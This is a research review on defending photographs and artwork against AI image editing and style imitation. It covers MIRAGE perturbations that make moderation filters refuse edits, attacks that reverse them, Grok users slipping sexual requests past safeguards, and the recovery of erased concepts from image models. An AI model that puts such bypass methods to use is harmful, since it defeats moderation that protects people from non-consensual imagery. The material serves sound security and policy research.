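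Companies that offer image editing ban certain uses, such as making sexual or violent pictures, and enforce the ban with a *moderation filter*. The filter checks the uploaded picture before the editor changes it. If the filter classifies the picture as forbidden, the editor refuses to edit it, whatever the user asked for. Nasery and colleagues designed MIRAGE to exploit this by perturbing an ordinary photograph until the filter classifies it as forbidden.

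The companies don't publish their filters, so MIRAGE computes the perturbation on eight public surrogate models. Most resemble CLIP, which matches pictures with text by turning both into lists of numbers called embeddings. The set also includes DINOv2, which handles only pictures, and ShieldGemma 2, an open-weight moderation model. The objective is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{8}\ \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{y \in T} \cos\big(F_i(x+\delta),\ F_i(y)\big)$$

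Here $F_i$ is the embedding from surrogate $i$, and $T$ is a set of forbidden examples. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. For ShieldGemma, the model's own score for unsafe content replaces the cosine. In the main tests, $T$ contained five sexually explicit pictures and three short texts, so the perturbation moved the photograph toward sexual content in all eight models.

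Most of these models accept only small pictures, typically 224 or 336 pixels on each side, while people post much larger ones. MIRAGE therefore scores both a shrunken copy of the photograph and random patches at full size. With a budget of 8/255, adding the patches raised Grok's refusal rate from 17% to 75%. MIRAGE also applies random cropping, blurring and compression during the computation, much as MetaCloak does.

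### Why filters are easier to fool than generators

Image generators differ widely in design, but moderation filters all have to recognize much the same content. Nasery and colleagues argue that this makes it easier for perturbations to transfer between filters. A filter also makes a yes-or-no decision, so the perturbation only has to push one score past a threshold. Companies have reason to set that threshold low, because a harmful picture can damage them far more than an unnecessary refusal.

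Using several surrogates helps because the differences between them partly cancel. Suppose the change that most raises a filter's score has two parts, one of length 1 that all such models share and one of length 3 that is specific to that model. A perturbation of length 1 fitted to a single surrogate would raise an unfamiliar filter's score by about 0.32. Fitting it to the average of four surrogates would raise the score by 0.55, and fitting it to the average of eight would raise it by 0.69. The increase could not exceed 1, however many surrogates were used.

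The experiments show similar diminishing returns. With a budget of 8/255, Grok's refusal rate rose from 52% with four surrogates to 77% with six, but was 75% with eight.

The filters differ more than the argument suggests, though. When the team replaced the sexual examples with violent ones and used a budget of 16/255, Grok refused 96% of the photographs, GPT-Image-2 refused 73% and Gemini only 27%. The protector therefore has to guess which kind of content each company polices most strictly. This result also supports the explanation that the filters cause the refusals, since the type of forbidden content would hardly matter if the editors were just failing on noisy pictures.

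### Refusal rates on three editors

The main test used the same 148 pictures and perturbation budget of 16/255 as the team's tests of older protections. Those protections had stopped at most about one edit in seven. One hundred of the pictures came from a collection of varied editing tasks, and the other 48 were photographs of people, each paired with a request to place the person in an office. GPT-Image-2 refused to edit any of the pictures, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image refused 88.5% and Grok Imagine refused 94.0%.

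Nasery and colleagues give no refusal rate for unprotected pictures, but another of their tests serves as a rough control. They perturbed pictures within the same budget by repeatedly querying OpenAI's public moderation service and keeping changes that raised its score. The three editors refused 0% to 4% of those pictures, so they rarely refuse a picture just because it's perturbed. The test also shows that fooling OpenAI's public filter isn't enough to fool the one inside its editor.

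All three editors refused to edit any of the 48 photographs of people. Given the overall rates, Gemini must have refused about 83 of the other 100 pictures, and Grok about 91. So MIRAGE was most reliable on the pictures that people most need to protect, at least for this one harmless request.

A fainter perturbation causes fewer refusals. For the photographs of people, refusal rates were 75% to 90% at a budget of 8/255 and 17% to 50% at 4/255. Nasery and colleagues acknowledge that the larger budgets leave visible flaws. Protecting one 1,024-by-1,024-pixel picture also takes 15 minutes on a data-center graphics card.

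### When the adversary processes the photograph first

The team then processed the 48 protected photographs before sending them to the editors. The table shows only outright refusals.

| Processing | GPT-Image-2 | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blurring, JPEG compression or halving the size | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Simulated photo of a screen | 92% | 83% | 88% |
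| Conversion to grayscale | 90% | 77% | 85% |
| Square crop with more contrast and sharpening | 73% | 77% | 75% |
| Cleaning with a local FLUX model | 56% | 65% | 78% |
| Reversing the perturbation | 8% | 11% | 6% |

MIRAGE is designed to withstand blurring, compression and resizing, so its perfect scores against them are not surprising. The square crop matters more in practice because it imitates how social media sites make preview images, so a photograph could lose part of its protection without anyone trying to remove it.

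For the cleaning test, the adversary asked a small open-weight model to remove the noise, as Pleimling and colleagues had done, and then sent the cleaned photographs to the commercial editors. The editors still refused more than half of them. That is better than most older protections did against generative cleaning, but the adversary could retry with other photographs or cleaning models.

Reversing the protection was far more effective. The adversary used four public models similar to the protector's to compute a second perturbation that moved the photograph away from forbidden content, which took less computation than the original protection. The adversary doesn't need access to the company's filter, because if a perturbation toward forbidden content transfers to the filter, one away from it can too.

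A vision-language model compared the people in the pictures and judged that, after reversal, another 40% of GPT-Image-2's results passed the filter but showed someone else. For Gemini and Grok, the figure was only 4% to 6%. Counting these as successes for MIRAGE would raise its score on GPT-Image-2 from 8% to 48%. But the second perturbation may have caused some of these mismatches, and the editor may also change faces in unprotected photographs. The paper includes no comparison that would separate these causes.

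An adversary can avoid the filter by running an open-weight model locally to edit the photograph. Nasery and colleagues call this the most potent attack on MIRAGE. They reply that commercial editors produce better pictures, but the open-weight FLUX.2 completed most tasks with unprotected photographs in Grebe and colleagues' tests.

A protector who knows which local model the adversary will use can combine MIRAGE with a PhotoGuard-style perturbation. In example pictures, the combination made commercial editors refuse and spoiled edits by a small FLUX model. The team gives no success rates for the combination, and the protector again has to guess the adversary's model.

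### Depending on the company's filter

MIRAGE blocks every edit, including ones the owner wants. Someone who kept only the protected copy of a photograph could not use these editors to brighten it or remove a stranger from the background. The editors would also refuse friends who wanted to turn the photograph into a birthday card.

A social media site that screens uploads with a similar filter might also misclassify the photograph, then block it or penalize the person who posted it. The risk is especially serious for pictures of children, because a filter might flag them as child sexual abuse material. Nasery and colleagues did not test how such sites would respond.

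The company can also end the protection without telling anyone. How often MIRAGE made Grok refuse changed considerably between early and mid-June 2026, probably because xAI changed its system. The team reran all its experiments on June 10 so that the results would be comparable. A person who protected a photograph that day can find out whether the protection still works only by uploading the photograph to each editor again.

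A company could weaken MIRAGE while trying to make its service safer. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) used similar surrogate models to get forbidden requests past the moderation of commercial models, the opposite of MIRAGE's purpose. If a company trains its filter to resist such perturbations, the filter may also resist MIRAGE's. Low thresholds favor MIRAGE, but companies have no particular reason to keep a filter easy to fool.

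### PhotoGuard's proposal for cooperation

Salman and colleagues proposed in 2023 that model developers offer a service through which people and online platforms could protect pictures against the developers' own models. Developers would also train each new model to respond to the old perturbations as earlier models did, so that pictures already protected would stay protected when the new model came out. This training would deliberately create a *backdoor*, in which a hidden pattern triggers a particular response.

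This would address the main disadvantage of acting first, because the developer that supplies the perturbation also builds the next model and can keep the two compatible. It also has full access to its own model, so it doesn't need surrogate models.

Under the proposal, an adversary could still remove the perturbation from a picture before uploading it. The proposal also covers only models whose developers take part, and someone with an open-weight model might train the backdoor away. Salman and colleagues doubted that every developer would volunteer, and wrote that policy should "encourage—or compel" them.

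X, the social network that shares an owner with xAI, has since introduced a much simpler form of cooperation. Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* describes a switch that people can set when they upload a picture. It needs no perturbation because X records the uploader's choice. But it blocks only edits that someone requests by tagging Grok in a reply, so anyone who gives Grok the picture another way can still edit it.

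### The Grok images of 2025–2026

The switch followed an episode in which Grok produced sexualized images of real people on a huge scale. The fullest official account is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). In July 2025, xAI had given Grok a new image model that preserved people's faces better. On December 23 and 24, it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other people. Users soon found innocent-sounding words that got sexual requests past the safeguards.

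X and xAI began investigating on December 28. On January 8, 2026, they introduced stronger technical measures for Grok's public account on X, and on January 14 they extended them to its other services. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images between December 29 and January 8, including more than 23,000 of children. The estimate in news reports was lower, at 1.8 million for about the same period. The Canadian office took no position on the exact number.

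Grok did have filters. xAI told the office that it checked both requests and results, partly by looking for keywords such as "child". But xAI's own risk assessment had rated the occasional creation of sexualized deepfakes a "low" risk. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. X's three annual risk reports to the EU did not assess Grok.

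Nobody tested MIRAGE on Grok during the episode. Its effect doesn't depend on the wording of the request, so it might have stopped some of these edits if Grok was checking uploaded pictures for sexual content. The perturbation would not have affected a filter that checked only for keywords. MIRAGE's 94% refusal rate on Grok comes from a June test, after xAI had tightened its safeguards.

The January measures appear to have helped, though not enough. AI Forensics, another nonprofit, found people in minimal clothing in more than half of the Grok images it sampled from around New Year, and in close to 10% by mid-January. Not all such pictures are sexual or made without consent, but the drop is large, and it didn't depend on anyone protecting their photographs. X reported that violations involving unwanted sexual content had fallen by about half, but the Canadian office objected that X never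 said how many there had been. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) recounts that Reuters found Grok still made sexualized images even when users said the subjects had not consented.

On June 11, 2026, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that X and xAI had broken Canadian privacy law. It found that they had not obtained valid consent from the people in the pictures and that their safeguards were insufficient. The office recommended suspending Grok's image tool until the companies could show that the safeguards worked. The companies disagreed with the findings and kept the tool running, but promised audits and regular monitoring. The office considered the matter unresolved, and the commissioner called for the power to issue orders and fines.

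Other regulators have been slower to reach conclusions. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the UK regulator opened its case on January 12 and had not decided by October 14 whether X broke the law. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December, according to Vergnolle.

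Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that create child sexual abuse material. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers must have adequate technical safeguards before they offer a system in the EU. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

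The ban also covers photographs that are already online, because it doesn't require owners to protect their pictures first. But it leaves out most other unwanted edits, such as placing a fully clothed person at an event they never attended. MIRAGE can block those too, for as long as the company's filter reacts to the perturbation.

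## Is a protection that can be removed still worth using?

A removable protection can still help someone who would post the picture anyway and is mostly worried about casual imitators. It can do harm if people rely on it to post pictures they would otherwise have kept private. The Glaze team and its critics agree on many of the technical facts, but they disagree about whether the extra work of removing the protection deters enough people and whether artists understand how little the tools guarantee.

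### The argument for imperfect tools

The Glaze team calls security "an ongoing battle" in its reply to Hönig and colleagues. It compares Glaze to antivirus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which people rely on even though they all let some attacks through. The team argues that imitation harms artists every day, so a tool can do a lot of good before someone breaks it. The team will then repair it, and artists will protect their pictures again. Shawn Shan, who wrote Glaze's algorithm, also makes the comparison with firewalls in ABC News' *Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work*, and says artists shouldn't "blindly trust" the tools.

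On its University of Chicago page about Glaze, the team also says it hopes the tool will protect artists while slower legal and regulatory efforts take hold. Ben Zhao, who co-leads the lab, was still working on both the tools and the legal and policy side in September 2026, according to IEEE's announcement of a talk, *Protecting Human Creators from Generative AI*, which covers the tools and the lab's dealings with legislators, unions and lawyers.

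Hönig and colleagues write that insecure tools may mislead artists into releasing work they would have held back, and that tools with so much press coverage need very strong evidence behind them. They don't go as far as claiming that imperfect protection is worse than none, which is how the reply describes the critics' message. Much of their criticism wouldn't apply to a tool whose users understood its limits.

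Unlike an antivirus update, an update to Glaze can't protect a copy of a picture that someone has already saved. Protecting a picture again helps only against people who can't find the older copy, and Hönig and colleagues point out that an internet archive may still have it.

Posting a protected copy of a picture that is already online without protection can even help an adversary. *BridgePure* (2024) describes a removal method that learns from as few as 5 or 10 pairs of original and protected artworks. An artist who applies Glaze to older posts supplies such pairs to anyone who saved both versions.

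The artist would also have to protect everything again after every major update. At the speeds in the original Glaze paper, a portfolio of 500 pictures would take 10 hours on a powerful graphics card or about 61 hours on an ordinary processor.

### How much work is removal?

The table gives estimated times for 20 pictures, about as many as an imitator needs, based on published times per picture. The fine-tuning time is the Glaze team's own figure.

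| Task | Hardware | Time for 20 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting with Glaze | Ordinary processor | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| Protecting with Glaze | Powerful graphics card | 24 minutes |
| Cleaning with GrIDPure | Data-center graphics card | About 40 minutes |
| Cleaning with DiffPure | Graphics card with about 4 GB free | Under 3.5 minutes |
| Fine-tuning a model | Cheap consumer graphics card | Under 20 minutes |

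These comparisons are rough because the hardware and picture sizes differ. If fine-tuning takes 20 minutes, DiffPure adds only about a sixth to the imitator's computing time, while GrIDPure triples it. Hönig and colleagues' main results don't include a time for noisy upscaling, the most effective method in their tests, and LightShed's project page doesn't list its running time.

These figures also leave out the time a beginner needs to find the software and get it running, which probably deters more people than the computing does. That obstacle shrinks when someone packages a removal method for easy use, or when a general image model can remove the protection from a picture on request.

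### Companies that scrape in bulk

A company that collects billions of pictures isn't interested in any particular artist, so Glaze does little to discourage it. Shan, Ding and colleagues themselves call Glaze and Mist insufficient for this purpose, and they developed Nightshade in response. Zhao says in Leeson and Ryssdal's *The “poison pill” that protects artists’ work from AI scraping* (2024) that Nightshade's goal is "to raise the price for unauthorized training on scraped data".

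If a company doesn't check for poisoned pictures, Nightshade can damage its model, but only if many artists act together, as Brown Political Review's *Pick Your Poison* points out.

If the company does check, the effort required depends on how hard the altered pictures are to find. Shan, Ding and colleagues argue that any detector would have to work on millions or billions of pictures. LightShed makes this less of an obstacle because it finds nearly all of Nightshade's pictures without flagging clean ones.

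Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025) counts 5.8 billion pictures in LAION-5B, a collection used to train image models. Cleaning all of them at ten seconds each would take about 16 million hours on one graphics card. If we assume a detector needs a hundredth of a second per picture, scanning them all would take about 16,000 hours on one card, or a week on 100 cards. The company would then have to clean only the pictures the detector flagged, which would take about 2,800 hours for a million pictures.

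Detection therefore makes removal practical, but it also makes it easy to leave the pictures out. Discarding a million pictures would still leave a company with more than 99.9% of its data. Nightshade's developers would count that as a success, but a company that especially wanted professional art might still clean the pictures and use them. So LightShed removes most of Nightshade's threat to the model, but whether the artist gets what they wanted depends on whether the company discards the pictures or cleans them.

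Artists can also object to bulk collection by using a website file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) tested this and found that, among major crawlers that gather AI training data, only ByteDance's Bytespider ignored the file. Robots.txt doesn't alter the pictures, so it may be a better first step than Nightshade for artists who can use it. But most of the more than 1,100 artist websites in the study used hosting services that don't let customers edit the file. Robots.txt also doesn't stop people from saving pictures by hand.

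### People who imitate one artist

The argument that a removable protection still makes imitation harder is strongest for casual imitators. Hönig and colleagues found that when nobody tried to remove Glaze, raters judged imitations of protected work better than imitations of unprotected work only about 30% of the time. Someone who runs a popular script with its default settings will often get a worse picture. They may not know why, because protected pictures carry no label, as *GLEAN* notes. Some will give up, and others will move on to an artist who doesn't use the tools.

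These tests only compared pictures, though, so they don't show how many real imitators would give up. The advantage may also disappear when the popular script or model changes.

A more persistent imitator doesn't need to know whether a picture is protected. *GLEAN* suggests training one model on cleaned pictures and another on the pictures as found, then keeping the better result. If fine-tuning takes 20 minutes, the extra training run is little trouble for someone who has already chosen a particular artist.

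### When false confidence does harm

Whether a weak tool helps an artist depends on what they would have done without it. Suppose an artist expects 100 units of harm from imitation if they post their work unprotected. A tool removes 20% of that harm, but the artist believes it removes 90%. They will then post whenever they expect to gain more than 10 units, even though the real harm is 80.

| Gain from posting | Result without the tool | Result with the tool | Effect of the tool |
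|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 (doesn't post) | 50 − 80 = −30 | −30 |
| 90 | 0 (doesn't post) | 90 − 80 = 10 | +10 |
| 150 | 150 − 100 = 50 | 150 − 80 = 70 | +20 |

Even this weak tool helps artists who have to post their work to find jobs, but it leaves artists worse off if they post because of it when they would sensibly have kept their work offline. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right about different artists, and the overall effect depends on how many artists are in each group.

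The second group could be large, since about half of the artists in the Glaze team's survey who shared work online expected to post less or take work down. But there is little evidence on whether Glaze changes their minds. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) calls the acceptance and use of such tools "understudied".

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* offers indirect evidence from a survey of 203 artists who share their work online. Of these, 83% had taken steps against AI, and 71% of that group used Glaze. Artists also commonly posted less work or posted at lower resolution, so at least some remained cautious after the tools came out. The survey spread through artists' own networks, so it probably overstates how many artists use Glaze. Some of the paper's co-authors also developed Glaze, according to UC San Diego's *How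 Can Visual Artists Protect Their Work from AI Crawlers*.

The same survey suggests that artists will use a protection they don't trust. Of those who had never heard of robots.txt, 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it. Yet after reading an explanation, 75% of those who understood it said they would likely use it. If artists think about Glaze in the same way, fewer of them are falsely confident in it than Hönig and colleagues fear.

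Artists get mixed information about Glaze. The University of Chicago page lists seven ways to try to defeat it, including cropping, compressing and adding noise, and states that "None of those things break Glaze". Further down, the page warns that Glaze is "not a permanent solution" and links to the noisy upscaling attack, which begins by adding noise. A reader who stops after the first passage will be misled. In March 2025, nine months after that attack became public, Chicago magazine still told readers that Glaze "ensures the output looks completely different from the artist's style".

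### What artists want from the tools

Some artists see the tools as part of a shared fight. Kim Van Deun, whose email led to Glaze, told Chicago magazine that she prefers Nightshade because she expects it to have more impact. Heather Zheng, who leads the lab with Zhao, prefers to see both tools as a way to tell young people "that they have agency". *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (Taylor, Mire and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 15 queer artists in the United States, describes their refusal to use generative AI as collective resistance that takes continuing work. The interviews covered generative AI in general, so they offer little evidence of what people expect from Glaze.

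A tool can have value as a protest even if someone can remove the perturbation. But an artist who uses it this way should know that it may do little to protect their income.

Even a perfect tool would prevent only some of the losses artists report, because an employer who replaces an illustrator with a general image model doesn't need to copy that illustrator's style. Jiang and colleagues surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these artists, 54% said generative AI had reduced their income, and 90% said it had reduced their opportunities to earn. The survey may have attracted people with bad experiences, but many of the artists described clients and employers who wanted AI pictures or pressured them to use AI.

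### Should researchers publish attacks?

The argument over Glaze became personal in June 2024, when Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher and one of Hönig's co-authors, learned that Zhao had criticized him on a public chat server with 15,000 members. Carlini replied with *Why I attack* (2024), which explains when he thinks researchers should keep a weakness secret.

How soon Carlini publishes a flaw depends on whether anyone can fix it. As a student, he found a flaw in his university's enrollment system that would have let him change other students' records. He kept it secret for four years because publishing it would have invited abuse and the students couldn't stop using the system. When he found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, he gave OpenAI 90 days to fix it. But if someone breaks the encryption on a dataset that is already public, no fix can protect the copies people have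 downloaded, so in such cases Carlini publishes as soon as possible.

He puts Glaze in the last group. Nobody can update a picture that an adversary has already saved, and with each day of delay, more artists post work believing it's safe. He and his co-authors sent the Glaze team a draft to check for errors, but they saw no reason to wait for a fix.

In its reply, the Glaze team thanked the researchers for testing the tool rigorously and for "responsibly disclosing" their attack before publication. It announced that version 2.1 would be released the same day. The developers of IMPRESS had also shared their paper and code. *GLEAN*, however, reports that several attempts to contact the Glaze team went unanswered.

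Carlini's argument for publishing attacks early is convincing for artists who haven't posted their work yet, because they can use the warning. It is less reassuring for those who have, because although their pictures were already vulnerable, publication may teach the attack to imitators who would never have found it. Carlini calls early publication "strictly better", which ignores this risk. The risk was probably small for noisy upscaling, because its parts were public and easy to combine.

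One compromise is to publish the finding but restrict the code, as the LightShed team does. This makes the method harder to misuse, but it also makes the result harder to check. The Glaze team's own version of noisy upscaling produced worse pictures than Hönig and colleagues' code. If the Glaze team had not received that code, it might have underestimated the attack.

Glaze's code is closed "to raise the bar for adaptive attacks", according to the University of Chicago page. Secrecy has made outside testing harder without preventing it. Hönig and colleagues ran the released Windows program, and *BridgePure*'s tests used Glaze 2.1 on a laptop; both needed only the images Glaze produced.

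### Why sexual images are a different risk

An artist's losses tend to grow with the number of good imitations, so stopping most of them helps a lot. But when someone tries to turn a person's photograph into a sexual image, a single success may cause most of the harm.

Suppose ten people each make one attempt, and a protection independently stops each attempt with 80% probability. An artist can then expect two imitations instead of ten, but a person in a photograph still faces an 89% chance that at least one attempt will succeed ($1 - 0.8^{10}$).

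The adversary is also harder to deter. An imitator who wants attractive fantasy art can switch to another painter, but someone who wants to humiliate a classmate or a former partner won't settle for a picture of a stranger. They may need only one photograph, and the result only has to show a recognizable face, not reproduce fine brushwork or satisfy a buyer. The harm is harder to reverse than an artist's lost commissions, because nobody can reliably recall a sexual image once it has spread.

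False confidence is therefore more dangerous here. A perturbation may stop a casual attempt, but it isn't a good reason to publicly post a photograph that someone would otherwise have shared only with friends. That person may lose less by keeping the photograph private than an illustrator who finds clients by showing work in public. Many people don't have that choice because their photographs are already on a school's website or in a friend's public album, so safeguards in the editing services matter more for them.

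## Can an image model be made to resist personalization?

A developer can make an image model harder to personalize, but in tests published in November 2026, simple changes to the adversary's training removed much, and sometimes all, of this resistance.

Protecting the model instead of the pictures would avoid several problems with perturbations. It would cover photographs already online, artists would not have to run any software, and cleaning a picture would not remove the protection. But the developer has to act before releasing the model and know which people, styles or objects to protect.

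### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure trains a finished model to stop drawing something. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, use this training target (in slightly simplified notation):

$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, t, \varnothing) - \lambda\left[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, t, \varnothing)\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_{\theta_0}$ is the original denoiser, $c$ is a caption that names the concept, $\varnothing$ is an empty caption and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the erasure. The bracketed term is the change the caption makes to the prediction, and the model learns to reverse that change. Suppose the original denoiser predicts 0.2 at some position with an empty caption and 0.5 with the caption "gun". With $\lambda = 1$, the erased model learns to predict $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$ for "gun", so prompting it for a gun steers the image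 away from one.

Concept erasure changes how a model responds to certain captions, but the model may still be able to draw the concept. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) showed this for seven erasure methods. All seven worked when the prompt named the concept. The researchers then searched for a new pseudo-word, much as textual inversion does, that would make the erased model draw the concept. With these pseudo-words, a classifier recognized the erased objects in 58% of pictures, up from 10%, and a detector recognized the erased people in 67%, up from 8%. Human raters' average score for the erased art styles rose from 1.3 to 3.7.

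Later attacks don't need a pseudo-word either. *VisualErase* (2026) describes one that recovers erased concepts without using any text.

### How little training brings a concept back

In *IMMA*, Zheng and Yeh (2023) measured how fast fine-tuning reverses erasure. They used ESD, a standard erasure method, to remove ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. They then fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 20 pictures of the erased object. After three passes through the pictures, the share of generated pictures that a classifier recognized as the object rose from 1.3% to 45.5%. The share reached 91% for parachutes but only 2% for cassette players.

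Fine-tuning can also bring an erased concept back by accident. Li, Xiong and colleagues erased guns from Stable Diffusion with several methods and then fine-tuned the models on four photographs of a dog. Each cell in the table gives the basic rate at which prompts still produced a gun, followed by the rate for prompts that an attack had optimized to bring it back. Custom Diffusion is another personalization method.

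| Erasure method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBooth | After LoRA | After Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2%, 20% | 24%, 51% | 6%, 60% | 10%, 46% |
| UCE | 8%, 36% | 10%, 48% | 10%, 42% | 14%, 56% |
| ResAlign | 4%, 36% | 8%, 56% | 4%, 36% | 8%, 34% |
| SHACE | 0%, 10% | 6%, 16% | 2%, 18% | 2%, 22% |

ResAlign (2025) simulates later fine-tuning while it erases the concept. SHACE, the team's own method, builds on the observation that fine-tuning changes some of the denoiser's attention heads very little. (An attention head is a small unit that determines which parts of the input to combine.) In models with an erased concept, these stable heads also tend to return toward their original behavior during fine-tuning. SHACE therefore leaves the 30 most stable heads unchanged and makes its changes elsewhere.

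Leaving some heads alone clearly helped, since without this step the basic rate rose from 0% to 34% after DreamBooth. It is less clear that the stable heads are the right ones to leave alone, because preserving 30 random heads instead also kept the increase small, from 2% to 4%. SHACE did much better than the random-head version against the optimized prompts (16%, compared with 42%), but most of that gap existed before fine-tuning.

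Li, Xiong and colleagues concede that SHACE and similar methods offer no guarantee against someone who deliberately retrains the model on the erased concept. SHACE is therefore useful mainly for people who want to personalize a model and aren't trying to undo the erasure.

*Patronus* (2025) does address deliberate retraining. It fine-tuned a protected model on 200 unsafe pictures with captions and reports that the model's output stayed free of unsafe content throughout. But it used one common training procedure, and tests of other protections show that relying on a single procedure can be misleading.

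### IMMA's two-level objective

IMMA looks for weights that are a poor starting point for fine-tuning on a chosen concept. Its developers call this *immunization*. The problem has two levels:

$$\max_{\theta \in S}\ L_A(x'_I, c';\ \theta, \phi^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\ L_A(x'_A, c';\ \theta, \phi)$$

In the second part, the adversary trains on pictures $x'_A$ of the concept $c'$, choosing the values $\phi$ that minimize the training loss $L_A$ given the released weights $\theta$. These values may be a new pseudo-word, LoRA's small matrices or the model's own weights. In the first part, the developer chooses $\theta$ so that the loss on a separate draw of pictures $x'_I$ is still high after this training. The set $S$ limits the developer's changes to the layers that connect the picture to the caption. Anti-DreamBooth solves a similar problem by changing pixels instead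 of weights.

To save computation, IMMA simulates only one step of the adversary's training, updates $\theta$, and continues from the adversary's previous values in the next round.

Zheng and Yeh applied IMMA to the models with erased objects and repeated the LoRA training. The average recognition rate for the erased object was 2.2%, compared with 45.5% without IMMA. But the immunized models also became worse at drawing the other nine objects, whose recognition rate fell from 70.6% to 49.3%. Immunizing against garbage trucks reduced the rate for the other objects from 63.8% to 25.5%. Few people would choose a model this damaged if they could get an undamaged one.

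IMMA had less effect on erased art styles. It lowered the similarity between the imitations and pictures in the original style by about 6% on one measure and by more than 20% on two others.

For personalization, the team used four to six photographs of each of ten objects, such as a particular purse. The table gives the average drop in similarity that IMMA caused, measured with two image-comparison models.

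| Adversary's method | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 9% | 37% |
| DreamBooth with LoRA | 7% | 28% |
| DreamBooth | 2% | 12% |

IMMA backfired against DreamBooth for two of the ten objects, a chair and a lighthouse, which the immunized model reproduced more closely than the unimmunized model did. The ranking of the methods may reflect how much of the model each can change, since only full DreamBooth can retrain the weights that IMMA altered.

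IMMA avoided one weakness of protective perturbations. Mist stopped working when the adversary compressed the training pictures as JPEGs, but IMMA, which had been trained on compressed pictures, still worked. Zheng and Yeh support this with example pictures.

### When the adversary trains differently

In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested IMMA and two later methods, MIMA and CLAMP, against adversaries who didn't train exactly as the developer had assumed. MIMA immunizes a model against several concepts at once, and CLAMP is meant to withstand thousands of training steps. The table gives the average percentage by which immunization lowered the similarity to an artist's style. IMMA and CLAMP were tested on five artists, and MIMA on four groups of two or three.

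| Adversary's change | IMMA | CLAMP | MIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 29.5 | 20.8 |
| Different training pictures | 13.3 | 21.3 | not tested |
| Reworded captions | 9.1 | 23.6 | 8.2 |
| Rescaled weights | 8.1 | 9.6 | not tested |
| Different size of training step | 3.5 | 9.2 | −5.3 |

A negative score means the immunized model learned the style *better* than the ordinary one. "Rescaled weights" means the adversary multiplied some weights and divided others in a way that left the model's output the same but changed how the model responds to training.

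Changing the learning rate had the largest effect, and people who fine-tune models often adjust it anyway. It hardly affected how well the unprotected model learned, so the scores changed because the immunized models learned better.

Li, Wang and colleagues also tested whether it helps if the developer anticipates the adversary's change. Immunizing with five captions instead of one made almost no difference. Rewording the captions still lowered IMMA's average score from 18.8 to 8.8. When the developer assumed the same step size as the adversary used, IMMA scored 6.0 at that step size, slightly below the 6.8 it scored without this preparation.

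These automated scores cover a few artists, and some vary a lot between runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. But another team also found that IMMA's protection can disappear. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recovered Van Gogh's style from models protected with ESD and with IMMA within ten passes of LoRA training.

In their test with nudity, IMMA kept part of its effect. Stable Diffusion produced 346 instances of nudity across 205 prompts, and erasure reduced the count to 59. LoRA training then raised it to 311 without IMMA and to 128 with IMMA.

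### Making gradient descent slow

IMMA's developers found by experiment that some starting points are hard to train from. Later work tried to explain why, using the curvature of the adversary's loss. Suppose the adversary trains only two numbers, $a$ and $b$, with the loss

$$L(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(100a^2 + b^2\right)$$

This is a long, narrow valley with its lowest point at zero. Its curvature is 100 times as large in the $a$ direction as in the $b$ direction, and this ratio is its *condition number*, $\kappa$. With step size $\eta$, each step of gradient descent multiplies $a$ by $1 - 100\eta$ and $b$ by $1 - \eta$.

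The steep direction limits the step size. At $\eta = 0.03$, each step multiplies $a$ by −2, so $a$ grows and training fails. At $\eta = 0.01$, $a$ reaches zero in one step, but $b$ shrinks by only 1% per step and takes 459 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. If the curvatures were 2 and 1 instead of 100 and 1, a step size of 0.5 would shrink $b$ that much in 7 steps.

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, build on a standard bound for losses of this kind:

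$$\|w_t - w^*\|^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \|w_0 - w^*\|^2$$

Here $w_t$ is the set of trained weights after $t$ steps and $w^*$ is the best possible set. A larger $\kappa$ weakens the guarantee of fast progress, so the developer tries to raise it for the harmful task and keep it low for useful ones.

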